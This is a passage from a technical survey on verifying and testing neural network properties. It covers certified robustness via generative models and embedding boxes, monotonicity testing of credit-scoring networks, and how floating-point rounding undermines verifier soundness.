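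*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a benchmark built this way. The inputs are handwritten digits, and the alteration is a shear, which slants them. Three verifiers settled all 72 queries, proving 65 and finding counterexamples to seven. Verification is therefore practical for networks of this size, which have several hundred thousand parameters.

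What the proofs cover is the output of the generative model, which may differ from real slanted digits. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a theorem about this difference. If training the generative model goes well enough, then with high probability every real altered image $\tilde x$ has some $z$ such that

$$\|z\|\le\alpha\quad\text{and}\quad\|G(x,z)-\tilde x\|\le\beta,$$

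where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are small constants that depend on the model's training loss. So a real altered image is near the certified set, but not necessarily in it. The proof extends to that image only if the ball of $z$ values is large enough and the classifier is also robust to a further change of size $\beta$.

A margin would provide that robustness. If the correct label's score led every other score by at least 0.5 on every generated image, and each score had a Lipschitz constant of 2, the label would hold for any further change smaller than 0.125. The benchmark requires only the correct label. The theorem also covers only the kind of change that the generative model learned, so a model trained on slanted digits provides no guarantee for blurred ones.

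### Boxes around sentences

Text needs a different construction because small changes to a sentence don't form a continuous ball. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) start with a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" and generate versions with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing. A language model turns each version into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. They then draw the smallest box that contains these embeddings, rotating the axes to make it tighter. A verifier checks whether a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label.

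Their safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025 has two such classifiers. One recognizes when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can disclose what it is, and the other recognizes requests for medical advice. Each embedding has 30 numbers. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best verifier settled all 1,080 queries, proving robustness in 433 and finding counterexamples in 647. Robustness failed on 60% of the boxes, although the developers had trained the classifiers to withstand changes within those boxes.

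Each of these counterexamples is a point in the space of embeddings, and most such points don't correspond to any sentence, which makes the counterexamples less alarming. This also weakens the proofs, because a classifier can be correct throughout a box that contains hardly any sentences a user would write.

Casadio and colleagues measured this by generating 144,500 edited versions of the questions about machines and 11,209 of the medical requests, and counting how many fell inside at least one box. The table shows the results for several kinds of box, together with the share of boxes that a verifier could prove for a classifier without robustness training. (They used a more precise verifier for the two middle rows.)

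| Set | Edited questions inside | Edited medical requests inside | Proved, questions | Proved, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube around each sentence, ±0.005 | 1.95% | 0.09% | 88.67% | 97.86% |
| Cube around each sentence, ±0.05 | 38.47% | 28.49% | 1.79% | 37.96% |
| Box around each sentence's edited versions | 47.67% | 28.74% | 11.69% | 61.57% |
| One box around nearly all sentences | 50.91% | 37.13% | 0% | 0% |

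A high proved share can be misleading, most clearly for the smallest cubes. A developer could report that 97.86% of the medical cubes are proved, yet all the cubes together contain only ten of the 11,209 edited requests. Larger sets contain more sentences but are harder to prove. Boxes shaped by edited versions contain more sentences than cubes of similar volume and are easier to prove. Training on the worst points in these boxes raised the proved share to 45.12% for the questions and 82.24% for the medical requests.

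Even the best boxes contain only 47.67% of the edited sentences, partly because an embedding is outside the box if any one of its 30 numbers is out of range. If each number independently had a 98% chance of being in range, all 30 would be in range only 55% of the time. Casadio and colleagues call the 47.67% encouraging because the boxes fill less than one part in $10^{22}$ of the region spanned by the training data.

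The 47.67% figure overstates the share of sentences with a guarantee, because it includes sentences in boxes that the verifier could not prove. If the proved boxes held a proportional share of the sentences, about 22% of the edited questions and 24% of the edited medical requests would be covered after robustness training. The real shares may well be lower, because larger boxes tend to contain more sentences and to be harder to prove. The edited sentences are also an easy test, because a program made them from the same training sentences as the boxes, using some of the same kinds of edit. A question that a user writes from scratch could be much farther from the boxes.

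A deployed program can at least check whether a new sentence is covered by computing its embedding and testing whether all 30 of its numbers are within the limits of a single proved box. If they are, the guarantee already proved for that box applies to the sentence; otherwise, the program can treat the sentence as uncertified.

The guarantee covers only the classifier's label, and the embedding may put a sentence with a different meaning in the same box. Casadio and colleagues used a language model to rephrase a question about whether the user was chatting to a human. It produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If this sentence's embedding falls inside a proved box, the classifier is certain to mislabel it. This error does little harm when it makes a chatbot disclose unnecessarily that it is a machine. It would be more serious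 in a filter whose proved boxes are supposed to contain only safe requests, because a dangerous request inside one would be certain to pass.

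## Testing by sampling and by search

To test whether a network is monotone, the tester runs it on pairs of inputs and compares the outputs. This requires neither a solver nor access to the network's weights. A single pair with outputs in the wrong order proves that the network isn't monotone. If every pair's outputs are in the right order, the conclusion depends on how the tester chose the pairs.

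### What zero violations establish

If 10,000 independent draws produce no violation, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about 0.03%. This limit comes from a rule that doctors also use. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminds surgeons that if none of $n$ patients had a complication, the risk could still be as high as $3/n$ (for $n$ above 30).

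A rate of 0.03% is 300 violations per million draws, which may be too many for a heavily used system. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million draws without a violation. The conclusion can also be wrong, since about one in 20 networks with a true rate of exactly 0.03% would show no violations in 10,000 draws.

The draws must be independent, which is easy to overlook when testing pairs. Suppose a tester picks 100 records and raises each in 100 different ways, making 10,000 pairs but only 100 independent records. If the network fails on 2% of records however the tester raises them, the chance of picking none of those records is $0.98^{100}$, or 13%. A tester who counted pairs would then report a limit of 0.03% for a network that fails 2% of the time. Counting records gives a correct but much weaker limit of 3%.

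The limit also holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. This is why Monteiro and colleagues' uniform penalty could look successful on random points and still fail on test records.

### A bad corner in ten dimensions

The ten-input hiring score shows how little random sampling can reveal about rare failures:

$$f(x)=x_1-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+\dots+x_{10}-9.8),$$

with every input between 0 and 1. The bad corner fills only $0.2^{10}/10!$ of the box, or about $3\times10^{-14}$, so a test with 10,000 uniform draws has about three chances in ten billion of hitting it. At a million draws per second, the first hit would take more than a year on average.

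A tester who raises every input to its maximum and then lowers $x_1$ finds the failure immediately. Extreme values are worth testing because developers seldom have data there and applicants with something to gain may aim for them.

More sophisticated searches can miss this corner. A gradient search changes the inputs in whatever direction lowers the score fastest. Outside the corner the score is $x_1$, so the search lowers $x_1$ without raising the other nine inputs. A search for the worst slope has the same problem, because the slope in $x_1$ is 1 everywhere outside the corner.

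Checking extreme values isn't reliable either. The score

$$x_1-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(0.1-\sum_{i=1}^{10}|x_i-0.5|\Bigr)$$

behaves like $x_1$ except very close to the center of the box. With the other inputs at 0.5, it falls from 0.4 to 0.3 as $x_1$ rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The region where it falls is half the size of the bad corner, and none of the box's 1,024 corners is near it. An exact verifier would find both failures, however small the regions.

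### What property testing guarantees

Computer scientists have studied how many times a program must evaluate a function to detect that it is far from monotone. The basic results concern functions with $n$ inputs and one output, all either 0 or 1. *A Polynomial Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity* (2015) defines such a function as $\varepsilon$-far from monotone if making it monotone would require changing its output for at least $\varepsilon 2^n$ of the $2^n$ possible input combinations.

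The edge test, which Goldreich, Goldwasser, Lehman and Ron introduced in 1998, picks a random pair of inputs that differ in a single position and checks whether the function's outputs on them are in the right order. It never rejects a monotone function. According to *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), each trial rejects an $\varepsilon$-far function with probability at least $\varepsilon/n$.

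The proof repairs the function one input at a time. For each pair of points that differ only in the first input, it swaps the two outputs if they are in the wrong order. This makes the function monotone in that input and never increases the number of violations in any other input. Repeating this for each input makes the whole function monotone. If $v$ pairs that differ in one input were originally in the wrong order, the repairs changed at most $2v$ outputs, so an $\varepsilon$-far function must have $2v\ge\varepsilon 2^n$. There are $n2^{n-1}$ such pairs in total, so at least a share $\varepsilon/n$ of them are in the wrong order.

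About $3n/\varepsilon$ random pairs are therefore enough to detect an $\varepsilon$-far function with 95% probability. For $\varepsilon=1\%$, that is 3,000 pairs with ten input variables and 84,000 with 280, although the number of possible combinations of their values grows from 1,024 to about $10^{84}$.

The factor $n$ appears because a function can violate monotonicity badly in one variable and not at all in the others. The function $1-x_1$ is as far from monotone as possible, since half of its outputs would have to change to make it monotone. But among pairs of inputs that differ in a single variable, only those that differ in $x_1$ violate monotonicity, and they make up $1/n$ of the total.

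In later tests, the number of evaluations grows more slowly with $n$. *A o(n) monotonicity tester for Boolean functions over the hypercube* (2013) reduced the dependence on dimension to $n^{7/8}$, and *New algorithms and lower bounds for monotonicity testing* (2014) reduced it to about $n^{5/6}$. The 2014 paper also cites a lower limit of order $\sqrt n$ evaluations for tests that choose all their inputs in advance and never reject a monotone function. In practice, the $n^{5/6}$ test can still need more evaluations than the edge test, because its number of evaluations is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, which is 100 million for $\varepsilon=1\%$, whereas the edge test's is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

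Most networks have numerical inputs and outputs. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri (2012) prove in *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* that the edge test still needs only on the order of $n/\varepsilon$ evaluations when the output can be any real number. If each input has $k$ levels, their generalized test needs on the order of $n\log k/\varepsilon$, and they later proved that no test can do better. This test has to compare distant levels as well as neighboring ones, because a function can be far from monotone even when few neighboring pairs are in the wrong order. For example, a function of one input with 1,000 levels might be 1 on the lower half and 0 on the upper half. Only one of its 999 neighboring pairs is in the wrong order, but half of its values would have to change to make it monotone.

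None of this helps with the bad corner. The function $x_1$ is monotone and differs from the ten-input score only inside the corner, so the score is at most $3\times10^{-14}$ from monotone. At that distance, the formula $3n/\varepsilon$ gives about $10^{15}$ pairs. This distance also gives every possible input equal weight, so a function that is close to monotone can still fail on most real records if those records occupy a small part of the input space.

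### Searching a copy of the model

Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, combine testing with verification. Their method works on any model whose predictions the tester can observe:

1. Run the model on a set of inputs, mostly random, and train a decision tree to imitate its predictions.
2. Translate the tree into logical conditions and ask a solver for a pair of inputs that the tree puts in the wrong order.
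3. Generate more such pairs by forbidding values the solver has already used or by forcing it into other branches of the tree.
4. Run the original model on these pairs. If it also puts one of them in the wrong order, that pair is a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, add the pairs on which the tree was wrong to its training data, retrain the tree and search again.

In a small example from the paper, a tree correctly classifies five past loan customers, whose loans never get smaller as their contracts get longer. But the tree offers someone with an income of $30,000 a high loan if their contract has lasted 9 units of time and only a medium loan at 10. The solver finds this pair directly from the tree's branches.

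Sharma and Wehrheim trained nine types of model on ten datasets and allowed about 1,000 test pairs per model. They compared their method with property-based testing, which generates random inputs to check a stated rule, and adaptive random testing, which spreads the test pairs as widely as possible.

| Models | Copy and solver | Adaptive random | Property-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 models | 68 | 58 | 42 |
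| 10 neural networks | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 LightGBM models with monotone constraints | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The table shows how many models each method caught violating monotonicity. The copy-based method was also the fastest on every model.

Many of these violations may have been easy to find. Logistic regression violated monotonicity on eight of the ten datasets. With two classes, this can happen only if a monotone feature's coefficient has the wrong sign, and then increasing that feature moves the score in the wrong direction at every input. Sharma and Wehrheim chose the monotone features partly from their own assumptions about the data, so some violations may reflect a wrong assumption.

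The LightGBM results are more informative about rare violations. LightGBM builds ensembles of decision trees and has a setting meant to make them monotone. Two of the ten models still had violations, which both random methods missed. Two models are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a model described as monotone by construction can have violations and still pass 1,000 well-spread tests.

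This method can also miss violations, because the tree learns only from the inputs it receives. It found none in nine models where the random methods did. Those models were trained on two datasets for which the tree was probably a poor copy. For the ten-input hiring score, random training inputs would almost certainly all lie outside the bad corner, so the tree would learn to imitate $x_1$ and nothing in it would direct the solver to that corner. A proof that the tree is monotone doesn't extend to the original model.

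### Four kinds of test on credit-style sequences

In *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, Tan applied random and directed tests to the same networks. The data are simulated borrowers, each with 24 successive exposures, such as balances. Exposures alternate between normal and stressed periods, with occasional spikes. A known monotone formula sets each borrower's probability of default, and about 25% default. Tan generated 50,000 training sequences and 10,000 test sequences for each of five random seeds.

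The main monotone network keeps two running numbers as it reads the exposures $x_1,\dots,x_T$:

$$e_t=\alpha e_{t-1}+g_1(x_t),\qquad m_t=\max\bigl(m_{t-1},\,g_2(x_t)\bigr).$$

The sum $e_t$ gives recent exposures more weight, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the maximum $m_t$ records the worst exposure so far. The final score is $F(e_T,m_T)$, where $F$, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are small networks with non-negative weights. The networks, the sum and the maximum all preserve order, so raising an exposure can't lower the score.

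Tan compared this network and other constructed models with ordinary recurrent networks (RNNs) and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network with a more elaborate memory. Tan also trained a further set of RNNs and LSTMs with a monotonicity penalty. For each training sequence, the training program raised about 20% of the exposures in five different ways and penalized any fall in the score.

All the networks then faced four kinds of test:

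- Random tests add a random amount between 0 and 1 to every exposure.
- Adversarial tests use gradients to look for increases that lower the score, with 50 steps from each of three starting points.
- One-step tests raise a single exposure.
- Structured tests raise the peak, a block of early or late exposures, exposures around a sudden jump, or low exposures by a tiny amount.

The next table gives the violation rates for two default formulas. Risk depends only on the highest exposure in the peak formula, and only on how far that exposure exceeds a threshold in the threshold formula. Each cell gives the peak formula's rate first.

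| Network | Random | Adversarial | One step | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone by construction | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| RNN | 9.5% / 40.5% | 40.7% / 62.7% | 39.3% / 42.7% | 40.0% / 46.6% |
| RNN with penalty | 6.3% / 28.4% | 30.7% / 48.3% | 34.3% / 43.8% | 35.7% / 49.0% |
| LSTM | 13.7% / 31.9% | 31.3% / 45.3% | 36.7% / 46.7% | 37.8% / 52.8% |
| LSTM with penalty | 6.7% / 28.8% | 25.2% / 43.7% | 36.0% / 39.8% | 36.1% / 44.6% |

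Each constructed model had no violations on 128,724 pairs, while the penalized networks violated monotonicity on about 35% and the unconstrained ones on about 39%. The measured rate depends heavily on the test. For the penalized RNN and the peak formula, random pairs alone would have given a violation rate of 6.3%, about a fifth of the adversarial rate. The totals of 35% and 39% also depend on the mix of tests, since more than half of the pairs came from one-step tests.

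The default formulas may explain much of this pattern. Under the peak formula, raising an exposure that isn't the highest usually has no effect on the true risk. A network that has learned this well has a nearly flat score in that exposure, so small errors will make the score fall about as often as rise. Random tests raise every exposure, including the highest, so the true risk goes up and the network's score usually does too. Under the threshold formula, raising every exposure still has no effect on the true risk of borrowers who stay below the threshold, and the violation rates in random tests are much higher. Many violations could therefore be tiny. Tan counted any fall larger than about one part in a million, and reports how often the scores fell but not by how much.

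The adversarial search also missed many violations. For the penalized LSTMs and the peak formula, raising one exposure lowered the score in 36.0% of one-step tests. At least about 36% of the sequences must therefore contain an exposure that causes a violation, and a perfect search would have succeeded on all of those sequences. The gradient search succeeded in only 25.2% of its attempts, so its failure to find a violation is weak evidence that none exists.

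Without the proof, the zeros in the first row would also be weak evidence. The 128,724 pairs are spread over ten trained networks of each kind, and many share a starting sequence. A single network was tested on only 2,500 random pairs. Even if all of them were independent, finding no violations would only put an upper bound of 0.12% on its violation rate. Because the proof already covers every sequence, the tests mainly check that the program implements the design correctly.

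These results don't show how well penalties can work in general. Tan used only one penalty weight, 1, and acknowledges that heavier weights would reduce violations at some loss of accuracy. Monteiro and colleagues came much closer to zero violations with a related penalty and a far larger weight. Tan also chose the two default formulas because unconstrained networks violate monotonicity most often on them. In a separate experiment, LSTMs of the same size had six violations over five seeds when risk depended on recent exposure, and 1,182 when it depended on both recent exposure and the peak.

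Making the networks larger didn't reliably reduce violations. Across four sizes, the total rose from 324 to 4,172 for the unconstrained RNNs and fell from 1,352 to 794 for the LSTMs. The constructed networks had none at any size, from four parameters to 6,788.

### Dropout, shifted inputs and missing data

Some lenders want a measure of uncertainty along with a score. Monte Carlo dropout is one way to get it: run the network many times, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and see how much the scores vary. This preserves monotonicity in Tan's network because dropout multiplies the non-negative weights by zero or a positive number, so they stay non-negative. Tan tested 200 networks with units switched off this way on 1,000 pairs each and found no violations.

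The guarantee holds only if both inputs in a comparison go through the same thinned network, as they did in this test. Suppose a score equals $x$ when a certain unit is on and 0 when it is off. If the program switches units off separately for each borrower, a borrower with $x=2$ could score 0 while one with $x=1$ scores 1. Using the same set of thinned networks for everyone avoids this.

Monotone samples can still estimate uncertainty poorly. The rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error was about 0.2 with dropout and about 0.76 with five separately trained monotone networks. The two methods' average predictions were equally accurate, and training five networks took five times as long.

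Tan tested distribution shift by multiplying all of the test borrowers' exposures by between 1.5 and 8. The last column gives the average number of violations over five such settings. Accuracy here is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter scores higher than a randomly chosen non-defaulter.

| Network | AUC, no shift | AUC, exposures × 8 | Violations, no shift | Violations, inflated exposures |
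|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone recurrent | 0.854 | 0.815 | 0 | 0 |
| Monotone, fixed summaries | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0 | 0 |
| RNN | 0.852 | 0.736 | 1,302 | 4,752 |
| LSTM | 0.853 | 0.800 | 1,182 | 4,803 |

The unconstrained networks violated monotonicity about four times as often on inflated exposures as on data like the training set, so testing only on the latter would have greatly underestimated the violation rate. The networks built to be monotonic stayed exactly monotonic, but the recurrent one became less accurate. The model with fixed summaries, such as the total and the maximum, kept its accuracy because multiplying every exposure by the same number hardly changes how borrowers compare with one another.

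When Tan tripled the exposures of only half the borrowers, every model got worse, and the monotone recurrent network's AUC fell to 0.775. A monotone score can't fall when exposures rise, so some non-defaulters with tripled exposures moved above defaulters in the risk ranking. The experiment kept the original default labels, so it represents recording errors better than real growth in debt.

Missing data gave similar results. Tan deleted exposures and filled the gaps with zeros, the previous value or an average. All three rules preserve order, and the constructed networks again had no violations. With 30% of exposures missing at random, the monotone recurrent network's AUC fell by 0.012 when the previous value filled the gaps and by 0.021 with zeros. The guarantee applies only to comparisons between borrowers with the same gaps, so a borrower could still improve their score by hiding a high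 balance that the program then replaces with zero.

### Comparing constrained models with each other

Researchers usually measure how much monotonicity reduces performance by comparing a constrained network with an unconstrained one. Tan argues that this is the wrong comparison for a lender that must have the guarantee. Many lenders already summarize a borrower's history with monotone quantities, such as a recent average or the number of months above a limit, and feed them to tree ensembles with monotone constraints. This system as a whole is monotone, so the useful question is what a learned network adds to it. Tan uses the term "matched admissibility" for comparing only models that meet the requirement.

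The learned network added little in most of these comparisons. When risk depended on recent exposure, its AUC was 0.003 to 0.004 higher than that of constrained trees with hand-made summaries. The two methods tied on two of the other four main formulas, and the network gained less than 0.002 on the remaining two. Its advantage was as high as 0.019 when the summaries weighted past exposures incorrectly, but combining two sets of summaries reduced it to less than 0.004.

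The learned network did not fully capture some patterns. When risk depended on the longest run of high exposures, its AUC was 0.806, compared with a best possible value of 0.833. When risk depended only on early exposures, its AUC was 0.689, compared with a best possible 0.761. Adding one suitable monotone quantity closed each gap. The network had no monotonicity violations in any of these cases, so testing for them would not have revealed the patterns it missed.

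Constrained trees can also satisfy the guarantee with scores that stop changing as the inputs grow. When exposures were multiplied by eight, trees using hand-made summaries gave 24% to 29% of borrowers the maximum score, and their AUC fell to between 0.784 and 0.790. A monotone neural network using the same summaries had an AUC of 0.848, compared with 0.815 for the learned recurrent network.

Tan found no violations in the constrained trees, which were also LightGBM models. The gradient search doesn't work on trees, so this result comes only from random, one-step and structured tests. The two faulty models that Sharma and Wehrheim found had also passed random tests. Tan used a different constraint setting, which may not have the same fault, but the tests alone can't show whether it does.

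The argument for matched comparisons is sound when the guarantee is mandatory, but a lender that can choose still needs to know how much predictive performance it would lose by requiring monotonicity. The simulations suggest that it would lose almost none. In ten comparisons with unconstrained RNNs and LSTMs, the 95% intervals ruled out an AUC loss of more than 0.0017. But these simulations favor the monotone network, because all five default formulas use the same two kinds of quantity that it tracks. Tan describes the results as consistency checks and says that synthetic data can't show how common such patterns are in real portfolios.

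A companion study by Tan provides some evidence from real data, including the records of 458,913 American Express customers. An unconstrained model with 188 features moved its score in the wrong direction in 9.1% to 15.2% of tests that raised one feature, while the constrained models never did. The development data determined which direction counted as right. On a measure that combines ranking quality with the share of defaults caught among the riskiest 4%, the unconstrained model reached 0.783. Keeping only features with a clear direction and constraining all of them lowered this result by about 0.014, and restricting the model to 15 summary scores lowered it by about 0.090. Most of the larger drop probably comes from discarding information, since the model had far fewer features.

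## Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most of the proofs described so far treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers usually run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of every operation to a fixed number of significant binary digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits (about seven decimal digits) and double precision keeps 53 (about 16). Because of this rounding, the program can compute a different function from the one the verifier analyzed. The verifier can also be wrong about the function it analyzed, because of its own rounding or a bug.

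### How rounding changes a sum

Just above $2^{24}=16{,}777{,}216$, single precision can represent only even whole numbers. The exact result of $2^{24}+1$ lies halfway between two of them, and the standard rule for ties rounds it back to $2^{24}$. Therefore

$$2^{24}+1-2^{24}$$

equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order matters too. In single precision, $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$ equals 1, although it contains the same three numbers. Double precision has the same problem at $2^{53}$.

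Each unit of a network adds up many products, often hundreds. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the program handles at once. On parallel hardware, the order can vary from run to run, so a network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if every property it reports as true holds for the network computed in exact real arithmetic. A verifier is practically sound if every property it reports as true holds for the deployed network. The deployed network's outputs depend on its environment, which includes the number format, hardware, software and order of operations. If the order can vary, the property must hold for every output that could occur.

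Carefully designed verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. With interval arithmetic, for example, a verifier tracks a lower and an upper limit for each quantity, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The exact result must lie between these limits, but Szász and colleagues prove that the deployed network's output can fall outside them.

Suppose a unit adds the numbers 1, 1, $2^{24}$ and $-2^{24}$, whose exact sum is 2. A verifier that adds them in this order never has to round, so its lower and upper limits are both 2. If the deployed program works in single precision and starts with $2^{24}$, each 1 is lost to rounding and the program outputs 0. The verifier's proof that the output is at least 2 is correct for exact arithmetic but not for the program. If the verifier had added the numbers in the program's order, its limits would have been 0 and 4, a range that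 contains both the exact sum and the program's output.

Interval limits are therefore practically sound if the verifier follows the program's order, precision and rounding rules. If the order is unknown or varies, the verifier needs an order that gives the lowest possible output. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give that output, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the right order is NP-hard in general. Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the deployed program still rounds.

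Researchers tested eight verifiers (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) on networks they had designed to misbehave only in certain deployment environments. All eight missed the harmful behavior. This rules out a general guarantee for deployed networks, but it doesn't show how often rounding matters in networks that nobody has tampered with.

In an earlier demonstration that involved no tampering, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020), the researchers found images that a network misclassified when run with a standard program, even though MIPVerify had declared the network robust there. They also showed that changing one pixel value by less than a millionth made the output fluctuate erratically. No ReLU switched on or off during these changes, so the fluctuation came from rounding. The rounding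 errors differed between programs that computed the same convolutional layer.

MIPVerify relies on a mixed-integer solver, and such solvers usually work in floating point. Rounding errors in the solver can make a verifier wrong even about the real-valued network. When Szász and colleagues tried an existing attack on this weakness, it misled three of the eight verifiers. Jia and Rinard say that solvers with exact or cautious arithmetic exist but are slow, and that as of 2020 nobody had used them to verify neural networks.

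### Certificates that allow for rounding

Lipschitz certificates usually overestimate how much the output can change. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, investigated whether this margin is enough to absorb rounding errors. The certifier under test was highly trustworthy because it calculated with exact fractions and its developers had formally verified its code.

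It still issued false certificates for three ordinarily trained image classifiers. Murray found some at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$, which are far too small to matter in practice. A search around every certified test image at the usual radii found none. But someone who controls the weights could cause false certificates at the usual radii for between 0.25% and 7.9% of certified test images.

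A larger Lipschitz constant can't solve the problem. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount between two inputs, however close they are, so the deployed network has no Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the real-valued network's constant and adds a separate allowance for rounding. An input $x$ gets a certificate of radius $\varepsilon$ if, for every competing class,

$$\hat m(x)-L\varepsilon-(E_{\text{center}}+E_{\text{ball}})>0,$$

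where $\hat m(x)$ is the computed gap between the two scores and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the gap. $E_{\text{center}}$ limits the rounding error in the gap at $x$, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ limits it at every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The argument needs both, because it goes from the computed gap at $x$ to the real-valued gap there, then to the real-valued gap at a nearby input, and finally to the computed gap at that input.

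In the earlier example, an image scored 3.0 for "cat" and 1.8 for "dog", and the gap could shrink by at most 4 per unit of distance. At a radius of 0.25, the gap is still at least $1.2-1.0=0.2$, so the certificate remains valid if the two rounding allowances add up to less than 0.2.

Murray calculates the allowances layer by layer. The error after a layer is at most the incoming error, multiplied by the most the layer can enlarge it, plus the layer's own rounding error. For a sum of $n$ products in single precision, the new error is at most

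$$\left((1+2^{-24})^n-1\right)\times(\text{sum of the products' absolute values}),$$

apart from a minute term for numbers close to zero. This limit holds for every order of addition, which avoids the search for a worst order. For the four numbers above, it is about 8, so the output must lie between about $-6$ and 10. That range contains both 2 and 0, but it is much wider than the interval limits.

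The method also has to show that no number becomes too large for the format. It covers activation functions that need no rounding, such as ReLU, but not sigmoid or tanh.

The next table shows the share of test inputs with a certificate in single precision. HIGGS contains particle-physics measurements, and the two EMNIST datasets contain handwritten characters. For the last column, an additional run in double precision gave tighter limits on the rounding errors.

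| Dataset | Rounding ignored | Rounding covered | Rounding covered, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the calculation, while the allowance for changes to the input, $L\varepsilon$, grows with the radius. In Murray's calculation, the starting size of the input is 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST task. On average, the rounding allowance was 1.09 times $L\varepsilon$ on CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times $L\varepsilon$ on EMNIST. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same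 architecture as the CIFAR-10 network and lost only 1.16 percentage points.

The measurements recovered about half of the loss on CIFAR-10, so at least that much of it came from loose limits rather than actual rounding errors. The method certified nothing in 16-bit precision, which many deployed networks use to save memory. The corrected check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found and took a few milliseconds per input. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the program that ran the experiments is unverified.

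### What rounding does to a monotone network

Networks with non-negative weights need no such allowance, because rounding preserves order. If $a\le b$, the rounded value of $a$ is never above the rounded value of $b$, although the two may be equal. Write $\mathrm{fl}$ for the rounded result of an operation. For any number $c$ and any weight $w\ge0$,

$$a\le b\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{fl}(a+c)\le\mathrm{fl}(b+c)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{fl}(wa)\le\mathrm{fl}(wb).$$

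The layer-by-layer proof for real numbers used only these two facts and an activation function that never decreases. So it also works for the deployed program, if the program performs the same operations in the same order for both inputs. Features with no required direction don't affect the argument, because they contribute the same rounded numbers to both calculations. Rounding can flatten a rising score over short stretches but can't make it fall.

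This result has three further conditions. First, no number may overflow, because overflow could lead the program to subtract one infinity from another and produce an invalid result. Second, the activation routine must itself be monotone. ReLU is, since it returns either its input or zero. A sigmoid routine approximates the true curve, and small errors could put two neighboring values in the wrong order. A routine that always returns the representable number nearest to the true value would be safe. Third, the program must not rearrange the arithmetic in ways that introduce subtraction. Winograd convolution, a fast method that Jia and Rinard tested, subtracts some inputs from others before multiplying, so non-negative weights don't guarantee that it is monotone.

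Adding numbers in a different order for different applicants can also break monotonicity. Suppose a score is the sum of three features in single precision. One applicant has the values 0.9, 0.9 and $2^{24}$, and the program adds the small numbers first. The sum is $2^{24}+1.8$, which rounds to $2^{24}+2$. Another applicant has 1, 1 and $2^{24}$, and the program starts with the large number. Rounding removes each 1 as it is added, so the result is $2^{24}$. The second applicant is at least as high in every feature but scores 2 lower. This could happen if a lender scores one applicant on a web server and another in an overnight batch on different hardware. For scores around 1, a single rounding error is only about $10^{-7}$, so reversals would usually matter only close to a cutoff.

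Tan's recurrent network adds numbers, multiplies them by non-negative numbers and takes maximums, and all of these operations preserve order after rounding. Tan found no violations, which is consistent with this reasoning but doesn't test it closely, because Tan counted only decreases in output larger than about one part in a million, and most reversals caused by rounding would be smaller.

The argument doesn't extend to every network that is monotone in real arithmetic. The design of Kitouni and colleagues limits the slope of a network $g$ and adds a straight line just steep enough to offset any decrease in $g$, but rounding can still make the sum decrease. For example, suppose $g$ computes $-x$ as $(1-x)-1$, and the design adds $x$. The exact result is always 0. In single precision, as $x$ rises from $2^{-25}$ to $1.5\times2^{-25}$, the output falls from about $3.0\times10^{-8}$ to $-1.5\times10^{-8}$.

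Networks that a verifier has proved monotone can have the same problem if they contain negative weights. If the real-valued slope is at least $\delta$ and rounding moves each output by at most $E$, the deployed outputs are in the right order whenever the inputs differ by at least $2E/\delta$. With $E=10^{-6}$ and $\delta=0.01$, that distance is 0.0002. Outputs for closer inputs may be in the wrong order, but by no more than $2E$. Rounding the reported score to three decimal places would make reversals rarer but larger, because a tiny fall across a rounding boundary would become a fall of 0.001.

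Integer arithmetic avoids these problems because adding integers is exact unless the total overflows, so the order doesn't matter. Jia and Rinard suggest using networks with integer-like weights and activations to eliminate floating-point errors, and Szász and colleagues consider fixed-point arithmetic a promising way to achieve practical soundness.

### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

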